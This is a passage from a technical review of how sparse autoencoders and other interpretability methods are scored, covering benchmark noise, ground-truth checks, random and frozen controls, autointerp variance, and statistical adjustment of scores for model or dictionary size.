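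Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these four. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, using three seeds for each. For single-latent sparse probing, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance in scores and the training seed for 71%. A different variant scored highest for each seed, though that would happen by chance about 38% of the time. Only seven of 34 scores gave reliable evidence of any difference between the variants: four measures from the reconstruction test, two settings of sae-probes, and RAVEL. The variants may be about equally good, so a score's failure to separate them does not show that the score is flawed.

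### Why more datasets helped

Sae-probes did best of the scores that don't measure reconstruction. It uses more tasks than ordinary sparse probing and trains the probe differently, with a penalty on large weights. The strength of the penalty is chosen by cross-validation, which tests several strengths on held-out parts of the training data.

The number of datasets probably explains only part of the improvement. If each dataset added independent noise of the same size, going from 5 to 113 would cut the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{113/5}$, or about 4.8. The standard deviation fell by a factor of about nine for one latent, so the better-tuned probe or the choice of tasks may also have helped. It fell only from 0.003 to 0.002 for five latents. The audit doesn't separate the two changes, so a benchmark designer who wants the same benefit would have to copy both.

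### Dictionaries with known features

To test whether scores track quality, Chanin used *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark built for the purpose. It generates artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. A few features are common and most are rare, as in language. About two thirds of the features form trees, in which a specific feature can fire only if its more general parent does. On average, 34 features are active at once.

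They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the network has features. Two measures compare an SAE with the true features. The first pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the absolute cosine similarities, which measures whether the decoder has the right directions. The second is an F1 score for whether each latent fires when its best-matching feature does.

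The benchmark gives a clear example of a capacity confound. Matching-pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They have fewer weights than an ordinary SAE because they have no separate encoder matrix, but their selection procedure is more flexible. They reconstructed activations best of the five architectures tested but scored poorly on both ground-truth measures. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance but matched the true features less well. The other architectures explained less variance. This is probably because overlap between feature directions gives a flexible encoder more ways to fit an activation with the wrong latents.

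Matryoshka SAEs showed the reverse pattern, reconstructing poorly but matching the true features best. Even so, their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while logistic regressions trained directly on the activations averaged 0.97.

### Which scores track the truth

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this benchmark, covering five architectures at seven L0 levels each, and built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. Autointerp requires real text and RAVEL requires a real language model, so the audit has no comparable check for either. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the two ground-truth measures.

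| Test | Latents used or removed | Correlation with correct directions | Correlation with correct firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

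*"Combinations" are concepts such as "this feature or that one", where the SAE has room for one feature but not the other. The TPP and SCR rows cover features that the SAE has room for.*

Sparse probing tracks the directions fairly well. It is less sensitive to latents that fire too often, because the probe can learn its own threshold for each latent.

Probing accuracy also saturates. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although their average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A frozen dictionary could therefore tie with a trained one on such a test without being equally good. Real concepts are harder to probe, and the single-latent accuracies in the frozen-dictionary experiments, around 0.7, are well below this ceiling.

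SCR looks acceptable with ten latents removed, but Chanin also tested an oracle, a dictionary of the first 4,096 true directions whose latents fire exactly when they should, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The correlation also varied with the artificial data. It was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more widely and −0.10 when features fired more often, though each figure comes from only five trained SAEs.

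With many latents removed, SCR fell as SAEs got closer to the truth, which suggests that its decline during training came from a flaw in the score. The evidence against TPP is less consistent. With 500 latents removed, TPP rose with correct directions and fell with correct firing. At its usual setting, it was unrelated to correct directions for features that the SAE had room for, but correlated with them at 0.42 for features that it had no room for. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests, so the SCR and TPP results that seemed to show wider dictionaries getting worse are now weak evidence. The audit did not cover absorption.

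### Random and shuffled SAEs on a real model

Chanin made two damaged copies of the 16,000-latent SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, and the other had random weights, with a threshold set to give the same L0 as the original.

| Score | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
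| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

*Averages of three runs. Some tests were smaller than usual, so the figures are comparable only within this table.*

Shuffling ruins the decoder and leaves probing and autointerp untouched, which confirms that neither test uses the decoder directly.

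The random SAE scores clearly worse than the trained one on probing and autointerp, so both scores depend at least partly on learning. But 0.74 is a high probing baseline for a random projection, and a reader who didn't know about it might mistake such an SAE for a weak but useful one. On autointerp, the random SAE scored slightly below the 0.71 that always answering "no" can earn on this benchmark.

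SCR separated trained SAEs from random ones very well here, despite its failures on artificial data. Telling a working SAE from a broken one is much easier than ranking working SAEs. TPP may not manage even the easier task, since the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over the three runs.

### Is a gap of 0.03 real?

Korznikov and colleagues report single-latent probing accuracy of 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.69 for the Frozen Decoder. The gap of 0.03 is below the threshold of 0.035, so one run of each could not show whether the trained SAE is better or the two are equal. The trained SAE also beat every frozen version at another layer and on Llama, which would be unlikely if all the gaps were noise. With five latents, the gap at the first layer is 0.05, about four times the threshold of 0.012.

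On autointerp, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder 0.87. This gap is also 0.03, but it exceeds the autointerp threshold of 0.016, so the trained SAE's latents do appear slightly easier to describe.

That comparison assumes that the two pipelines are equally noisy, but Chanin's threshold comes from tests of 1,000 latents per SAE, while Korznikov and colleagues tested 200. Chanin also used 200 latents in the smaller tests on the damaged SAEs, where the trained SAE's standard deviation was 0.010. That estimate comes from only three runs, so the factor of 2.78 rises to 4.30 and the threshold becomes about 0.061, twice the gap. However, Korznikov and colleagues judged each latent on 100 sequences instead of SAEBench's 14, which should reduce the noise by an unknown amount. Only repeated runs of their pipeline could show whether the autointerp gap is real.

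### What moves an autointerp score

Changing the seed leaves most of a grading pipeline unchanged. Van der Ben and colleagues changed the pipeline one part at a time, on about 250 latents from SAEs for each of two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. They used four collections of text, five random draws of activating examples, two explaining models, and three rewordings of each description, and they compared three SAE architectures. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

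Three of the four scores were versions of simulation, detection and fuzzing. For the fourth, purity, the grader rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept. The score then measures whether the latent's strongest activations fall on the texts that express it.

| Subject model | Score | Corpus | Draw | Explaining model | Rewording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
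| | Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| | Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| | Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus-8B | Simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| | Detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| | Fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| | Purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

*Percentage of the variance attributed to these five sources. The text of the study gives somewhat different figures in places.*

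Architecture never accounts for more than 15%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences between papers may reflect their pipelines more than their SAEs.

Two features of the data weaken this conclusion. The shares add up to 100% but leave out differences between latents, so they don't show how much of the total variation is noise. The corpora were also deliberately unlike one another, so a latent that scores badly on program code may be a latent for prose.

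The third problem is the effect of the draw. These are the average simulation scores for each draw:

| Subject model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Luck in choosing examples should mostly cancel out in an average over 150 to 250 latents. Here the averages differ by 0.6 between draws, and the draws rank in the same order for two models with entirely different latents. Purity shows the same pattern. The cause is more likely to be something common to all the latents in a draw, perhaps the order in which the grader saw the texts, than the examples themselves. If so, much of the "draw" share comes from this set-up and would not appear in other pipelines.

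Averages over many latents can also show differences that the shares don't. On Pythia, the ranking of the three architectures depended on the score. Average simulation scores ran from 0.60 for Matryoshka to 0.76 for the standard SAE, a slightly wider range than across the four corpora. But Matryoshka scored highest on detection, at 0.68 against 0.66 for the other two.

### Reading the intraclass correlation

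To measure how stable individual latents' scores were, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the variance between latents with the variance in a single latent's scores as the pipeline changes. An ICC near 1 means that latents keep their scores relative to one another. Values below 0.5 count as poor here.

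On Apertus-8B, simulation had an ICC of 0.93 under rewording, so 93% of the variation came from lasting differences between latents and 7% from the wording. Fuzzing had an ICC of 0.27 with the same rewordings, so most of the variation in its scores came from changes that were meant to preserve the description's meaning. On Pythia, simulation had an ICC of −0.02 across different draws, so a latent's score on one draw did not help predict its score on the next. A true share of variance can't be negative, but an estimate can fall just below zero when the true share is about zero.

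For example, the explaining model described one latent in nearly the same words on all five draws, as algebraic equations with variables. The latent's detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, a variation that comparing the descriptions would not have revealed.

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that researchers repeat the grading on several draws before interpreting a difference. They ask for an ICC of at least 0.5, and for the lists of top-scoring latents to overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance.

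### Why fuzzing did worst

Fuzzing had the lowest ICC of the four scores when the wording or the explaining model changed. It had the highest ICC under different draws, but even that was poor (0.35 on Pythia and 0.16 on Apertus). Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing responds to the surface wording of a description and should not be used alone.

Much of this has a simpler explanation. Their average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, so there was little real difference between latents to measure. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.03 for the latents' true scores and 0.05 for the noise. The ICC is then 0.0009 / 0.0034, or 0.26. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the same noise would give an ICC of 0.90. The tests were also short. In the examples they print, every fuzzing score is 0.50, 0.55 or 0.60, so one or two changed answers could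 reorder the latents.

Studies that rely on fuzzing are not all equally affected. Paulo and colleagues used 200 snippets per latent and found a median score of 0.76, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions, so their version had far more room to separate good descriptions from bad ones. In later work by Paulo and Belrose, fuzzing agreed with human judgements about as well as any automatic score did.

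A noisy score could have made trained and random networks look alike in Heap and colleagues' study. Their noise control is evidence against this, because its scores stayed near chance while those of the other networks were far above it. The fuzzing test could therefore detect a large difference, at least on average. Scores for single latents deserve less trust, such as the 0.95 for a latent that fired on "cou" and had the description "Polite expressions of gratitude". Rescoring that latent with several rewordings and a fresh set of snippets would be a quick check.

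### Do the scores predict anything useful?

Another way to validate an autointerp score is to see whether it predicts success at a practical task. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared autointerp scores with performance at steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to the activations to push the model's text towards a concept. The study covered 90 SAEs across three language models, five architectures and six levels of L0. A grader rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

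Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's rank correlation between the autointerp and steering scores was 0.30. If there are no ties, the SAE with the higher autointerp score also had the higher steering score in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Noise in either score would lower the correlation, so the underlying relationship may be stronger.

Sparsity may also explain part of the correlation. Among SAEs with matching L0, the correlation averaged 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.36. It was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs and about −0.2 for those with an L0 near 520. All 90 dictionaries had about 16,000 latents, so the comparison does not show whether wider dictionaries, which get higher autointerp scores, also steer better.

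The researchers then kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which roughly doubled the steering scores. They report that the link with interpretability vanished after this selection (correlation −0.07). But this second correlation is between autointerp and the percentage improvement in steering, not the steering score. A large percentage improvement is easier for an SAE that steered badly before selection, so the correlation could fall to zero even if the more interpretable SAEs still steered better afterward.

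## Adjusting scores for size: matching, baselines and detrending, 2025–2026

The 90 SAEs in the steering comparison all had about 16,000 latents, so differences in width could not explain why some scored higher than others. Matching systems on size is the simplest protection against a capacity confound. If sizes differ, researchers can report each system's gain over a control of the same size. They can also detrend the scores by estimating how scores rise with size across many systems, then comparing how far each system is above or below that trend.

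None of these methods works if the scoring setup also changes. When van der Ben and colleagues scored latents from Pythia-160M on program code instead of the Pile, a broad collection of mostly English text, the average simulation score fell from 0.71 to 0.57.

### What matching leaves free

An SAE has several kinds of size, and matching on one lets the others vary.

| Held fixed | Still free to differ |
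|---|---|
| Dictionary width | L0, and the number of latents per coordinate if the subject models differ |
| L0 | Width, and therefore how rarely each latent fires |
| Firing frequency | What the latents respond to, and which latents drop out of the comparison |
| Training compute | How much text each SAE sees, and how many examples each latent learns from |

Researchers can match dictionaries of different widths on L0 or on average firing frequency, but not on both, because the average latent in a dictionary with $m$ latents fires on a share $L0/m$ of tokens. At an L0 of 100, that is one token in 164 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents, and one in about 10,500 for a dictionary of about a million. Tian and colleagues reweighted latents to equalise the frequencies, but the result depends on the mix of frequencies chosen. A mix typical of narrow dictionaries, for example, gives little weight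 to latents that rarely fire.

Dictionaries of different widths also can't be matched on training text, compute and examples per latent all at once. The compute needed to train on one token is roughly proportional to width. A dictionary that is 16 times wider therefore takes about 16 times the compute to train on the same text, and at the same L0 each latent gets a sixteenth as many examples. If researchers match compute instead, the wider dictionary trains on a sixteenth of the text and each latent gets 1/256 as many examples. Giving each latent as many examples as in the narrower dictionary would take about 256 times the compute.

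Matching on more variables also leaves fewer comparisons. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, the overall rank correlation between autointerp and steering scores was 0.30. Matching on L0 nearly halved it, while matching on architecture lowered it to 0.26 and matching on language model raised it to 0.33. But each group with similar L0 contained 15 SAEs, five for each of three language models, so differences between the language models could still affect the result. Holding both L0 and the language model fixed would leave groups of five SAEs, with only ten pairs in each.

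### Gain over a control of equal size

A frozen dictionary has the same width, L0 and training text as the SAE it is compared with. Researchers can therefore ask how much of the trained SAE's gain over chance the control reproduces:

$$\text{share reproduced} = \frac{S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{chance}}}{S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{chance}}}$$

Korznikov and colleagues report headline autointerp scores of 0.87 for a frozen baseline and 0.90 for the trained SAE. On single-latent probing, the baseline scores 0.69 and the SAE 0.72. Chance is 0.5 on both tests, so the baseline achieves about 93% (0.37/0.40) of the SAE's gain over chance on autointerp and about 86% (0.19/0.22) on probing.

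These shares depend on the baseline. The Soft-Frozen Decoder, which supplied the autointerp figure, reproduces only 73% of the gain on single-latent probing, while the Frozen Decoder reproduces 86%. With five latents, the Frozen Decoder scores 0.80 and the trained SAE 0.85, a wider gap than with one latent, but the share is again 86%.

If each of the two single-latent probing scores were off by just 0.01, the share could be anywhere from 78% to 95%, so reporting it without an error estimate makes it look more precise than it is.

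The 0.03 gap on autointerp can also look small or large depending on the denominator. It is 7% of the trained SAE's gain over chance, but 23% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score.

The choice of chance level can also change the result. In Chanin's audit, the random SAE reproduces 67% of the trained SAE's autointerp gain if chance is set at 0.5, but none of it if chance is set at 0.71, the score a grader can get by always answering "no".

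The share measures how little the score depends on the part of the SAE that the control leaves untrained. Even a reliable share of 93% would not mean that 93% of the trained SAE's descriptions are empty, because the two dictionaries may contain different latents, and an average cannot show whether those latents represent the same concepts.

### A baseline for each model

A control can also reveal that chance performance differs between subject models, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* for an earlier test of image models. People saw images that strongly activated a unit and others that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. They could sometimes answer by elimination, without understanding what the unit responded to.

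To measure this, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range. These carried little information about the unit, so people should have been right half the time.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the original study | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain over that baseline, in points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
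| Gain as a share of the room above the baseline | 58% | 57% |

*The last row is calculated from the accuracies above it.*

Subtracting the baselines reverses the ranking, which Colin and colleagues take as evidence that raw scores are not comparable. But the reversal depends on using subtraction. If people answer by elimination whenever they don't understand a unit, the correction in the last row is the appropriate one, and it makes the two models practically equal. The control therefore shows that the original ranking was unreliable, but not that the reverse ranking is correct.

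### Six vision models of similar size

Colin and colleagues then designed a test with no wrong option to eliminate. They trained TopK SAEs on six vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. Two were trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models trained on broad data, either without labels (DINOv2 and DINOv3) or with captions (CLIP and SigLIP). Five of the six, all but the smaller supervised model ViT-S, had the same "base" size. Their SAEs each had 7,680 latents with 38 active at a time, so model size and SAE width could not explain differences among these five.

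For each latent, people saw nine strongly activating images with heatmaps of where the latent fired, plus a synthetic image that activated it. They clicked where they expected the latent to fire on a new image in one task, and described the latent in their own words in the other. An image-text model scored how well each description fitted the latent's images (plausibility), and a text model scored how closely different people's descriptions agreed. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

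| Model | Clicking score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

*Chance is 50 for clicking, by the study's definition, and 0.19 for plausibility.*

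The supervised ViT-B beat every foundation model of its size on clicking, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on clicking and agreement. The supervised ViT-S was smaller than the ViT-B and also had a dictionary half as wide, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of model size from that of dictionary width.

The clicking score adjusts for how widely a latent's activation spreads over the image. Let $p$ be the share of pixels at or below the heatmap value at the click, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the heatmap's average value. Then

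$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel of average activation scores 0.5, but random clicking has an expected score of $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.35 for a concentrated latent with $p_\mu = 0.8$. The adjustment therefore tends to lower the scores of concentrated latents. But models with more concentrated latents scored higher (rank correlation 0.91), so the adjustment is unlikely to have produced that result.

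Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is uncorrelated with ability, but six models are too few to support so strong a claim. The correlation between the clicking score and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, was −0.48, with an approximate 95% interval of −0.93 to 0.54. For image segmentation, the correlations with the three measures were −0.54, −0.77 and −0.69. None of these correlations is statistically significant, but they are consistent with a substantial trade-off between interpretability and ability.

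### Chance and fresh text for single weights

Researchers can require each explanation to beat chance on text that was not used to choose it, instead of comparing sizes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) applied this requirement to individual weights. Most weights in a weight-sparse transformer are exactly zero, and the study tested whether the remaining ones have simple roles.

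They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model. It wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify the positions where the weight mattered. To test a function, they restored the weight only where the function returned "true" and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They call this recovery. They then restored the weight only where the function returned "false", which gives the inverse. The score is

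$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

A function that returns "true" at random on a share $q$ of positions should have a recovery of about $q$ and an inverse of about $1-q$, which gives a score of $q$. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rejected functions that returned "true" on more than half of positions, so a random function should score at most 0.5. A weight had to score at least 0.75 to count as interpretable.

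But the best of 100 functions can score high by chance. The chosen function was therefore rescored on ten fresh slices of text. In the strictest test, its average score had to reach 0.75 and lie outside a band of two standard errors around a "not interpretable" level. The band is wider for weights whose scores vary more between slices.

| Model | Same text | One fresh slice | Ten fresh slices, with the band |
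|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*Share of sampled nonzero weights that counted as interpretable.*

Almost all of Pythia's apparent successes failed the strictest test. In the sparse models, about 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across slices, compared with 47% in Pythia. Stronger explaining models raised the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four subject models stayed the same.

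The two story models share an architecture, which makes them the fairest comparison. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that stricter testing widened the gap between sparse and dense models. For this pair, only the ratio grew, from 1.6 to 6.4, while the difference stayed nearly constant at 8.2, 8.2 and 8.1 percentage points.

The denominator matters here too, because the rates cover only nonzero weights and about 98% of the sparse story model's weights are zero. If the rates held throughout both models, 100,000 weights would include about 190 interpretable nonzero ones in the sparse model and 1,500 in the dense one. The sparse model's higher rate means that a randomly chosen nonzero weight is more likely to be explainable, not that the model contains more explainable weights. Most of the functions also only looked up a single token, so the test controls for chance but does not show that the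 explanations are sophisticated.

### Removing the trend

Detrending a score starts with a line fitted across systems of different sizes:

$$s_i = a + b \log_2 m_i + e_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of system $i$, $m_i$ is its size, and $b$ is the expected gain in score from each doubling of size. The residual $e_i$ is how far the system's score is above or below the score expected for its size.

In Paulo and colleagues' results, the median fuzzing score rises from 0.73 at 16,000 latents to 0.76 at 131,000, or about 0.01 per doubling. Suppose a new SAE with 16,000 latents scores 0.74 and another with 131,000 scores 0.75. Subtracting the trend leaves residuals of +0.01 for the narrower SAE and −0.01 for the wider one, which reverses their order. This is only an illustration, because two points are too few to estimate the trend line's error.

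To find out whether two measurements are related apart from size, researchers remove the trend from both. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out the steps for a partial correlation: regress each measurement on the control variables, subtract the fitted values, and correlate the residuals. For a rank correlation, researchers convert the variables to ranks first. With a single control $z$, the result is

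$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose an interpretability score and a measure of usefulness have a correlation of 0.6, and size has a correlation of 0.8 with the score and 0.7 with usefulness. The partial correlation controlling for size is (0.6 − 0.56) / 0.43, or about 0.09, so almost all of the apparent relationship disappears. If the correlations with size were 0.7 and 0.6 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.32. Modest errors in the inputs can therefore change the conclusion.

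### Size and family in 21 language models

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) used partial correlation to test four measures of how far a model shares representations between languages. They compared 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on English tasks, tested it in other languages, and checked which measures predicted how well it transferred. Larger models tend to do better on both the measures and transfer, so size could have produced the correlations.

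| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with transfer | Controlling for log size | Within-family p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | Whether a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 |
| ANC | Whether each neuron responds alike to translated sentences | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| GMM dominance | Whether tokens fit another language's cluster better than their own | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
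| CKA | Overall geometric similarity between languages | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Controlling for size made little difference, which can happen even when size matters. If size had a correlation of 0.6 with both ILO and transfer, the formula would lower the correlation between them only from 0.90 to 0.84. The adjustment can also raise a correlation, as it did for CKA. This would happen if, for example, size had a correlation of 0.6 with transfer and −0.15 with CKA.

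Model family made more difference. For the last column, Holmström and colleagues shuffled transfer scores only among models of the same family. Only ILO's correlation was significantly higher than in the shuffled data. The strong result for ANC seems to come from differences between families, such as their training data.

They recommend ILO because it survived each control. However, models within a family differ mainly in size, so the within-family test reintroduces size as a confound. Among the four families with enough models to test, ILO's correlation with transfer was 0.90 or higher in three and −0.10 in the other. A stricter analysis would control for family and size together, but with at most five models per family, little variation would remain.

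GMM dominance shows that a measure can keep its correlation after size adjustment and still be wrong. Its correlation stayed at 0.50, but its high scores reflected missing information about language rather than sharing. The method first discards directions with little variance, and in every model that scored high, only two directions remained at the layer with the highest score. Probes could no longer identify the language from those two directions, but they were 96–99% accurate on the discarded ones.

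### Intrinsic dimension in 255 vision models

In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) used a much larger sample of 260 models to test whether measures that need no labels could predict how accurately a linear classifier would work on a model's activations. The most consistent predictor was intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many numbers it takes to describe the activations. Models with lower intrinsic dimension tended to have higher accuracy. They calculated ordinary correlations on all 260 models and controlled for log parameter count on the 255 whose counts they had.

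| Image dataset | Correlation with accuracy | Controlling for log parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −0.60 | −0.43 |
| ImageNet | −0.63 | −0.67 |
| Food-101 | −0.37 | −0.21 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | −0.66 |
| Places-365 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| EuroSAT | −0.21 | Significant; value shown only in a chart |

The relationship remained on five of the six datasets and disappeared on Places-365, where it had been weakest. Size explained part of the relationship on CIFAR-100 and Food-101 but none of it on ImageNet.

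For the ordinary correlations, Arputharaj and colleagues allowed for related models by resampling whole groups that shared an architecture, dimension and training objective. Their p-values for the partial correlations, however, match the standard formula for 255 independent models, so the weaker results, such as Food-101, may be less certain than they look. The relationship between intrinsic dimension and accuracy also depended on architecture, and among ResNets it was not significant on four of the six datasets.

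Dividing by size is a cruder adjustment than regression, and it can overcorrect. RankMe, which estimates how many directions the activations use, tends to rise with the length of the activation vector. On EuroSAT, RankMe's correlation with accuracy was 0.42, but dividing it by that length changed the correlation to −0.55. Division assumes that RankMe grows in proportion to length. In simulations, RankMe grew more slowly than that when a few directions held most of the variance, so division penalised longer vectors.

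### When adjustment removes a real effect

Regression has a deeper problem when size improves the thing that researchers want to measure. In Holmström and colleagues' study, the BLOOM model with 560 million parameters had an ILO of 0.25 and a transfer score of 0.44, while the one with 7.1 billion had 0.40 and 0.60. If the larger model shares more between languages and therefore transfers better, controlling for size removes part of the effect under study. The residual shows only whether a model does better than expected for its size, not whether it does well.

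Estimates from few models also have wide error bars. If the number of independent observations is closer to the number of model families than to the number of models, a partial correlation may provide very little information.

| Independent observations | Approximate 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.89 to 0.99 |
| 6 | −0.68 to 0.96 |
| 21 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 255 | 0.40 to 0.59 |

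*Calculated with one control variable. Intervals for rank correlations are slightly wider.*

Holmström and colleagues say their effective sample size for comparisons between families is closer to five than 21. They also describe their results as associations, because training data, architecture and scale vary together.

Neither of these studies adjusted scores of feature descriptions, and no published study appears to have detrended autointerp scores by dictionary width. SAEBench's dictionaries come in only three widths and also vary in L0, so a trend fitted to them would need to include both width and L0. Detrending would also remove any real gain from latents that a narrow dictionary has no room for.

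It would be better to subtract a trend measured on controls trained at several widths. Suppose autointerp scores rose by 0.010 per doubling in fully trained dictionaries and by 0.008 in partly frozen ones. Learning the frozen part could not have caused the 0.008 rise, so only the remaining 0.002 would be evidence that learning it becomes more useful as dictionaries widen. Random networks could serve as the same kind of control for the subject model. Heap and colleagues came close to this design when they varied width on a 160-million-parameter model, but measuring a trend that small would require many more latents per dictionary and several training seeds at each width.
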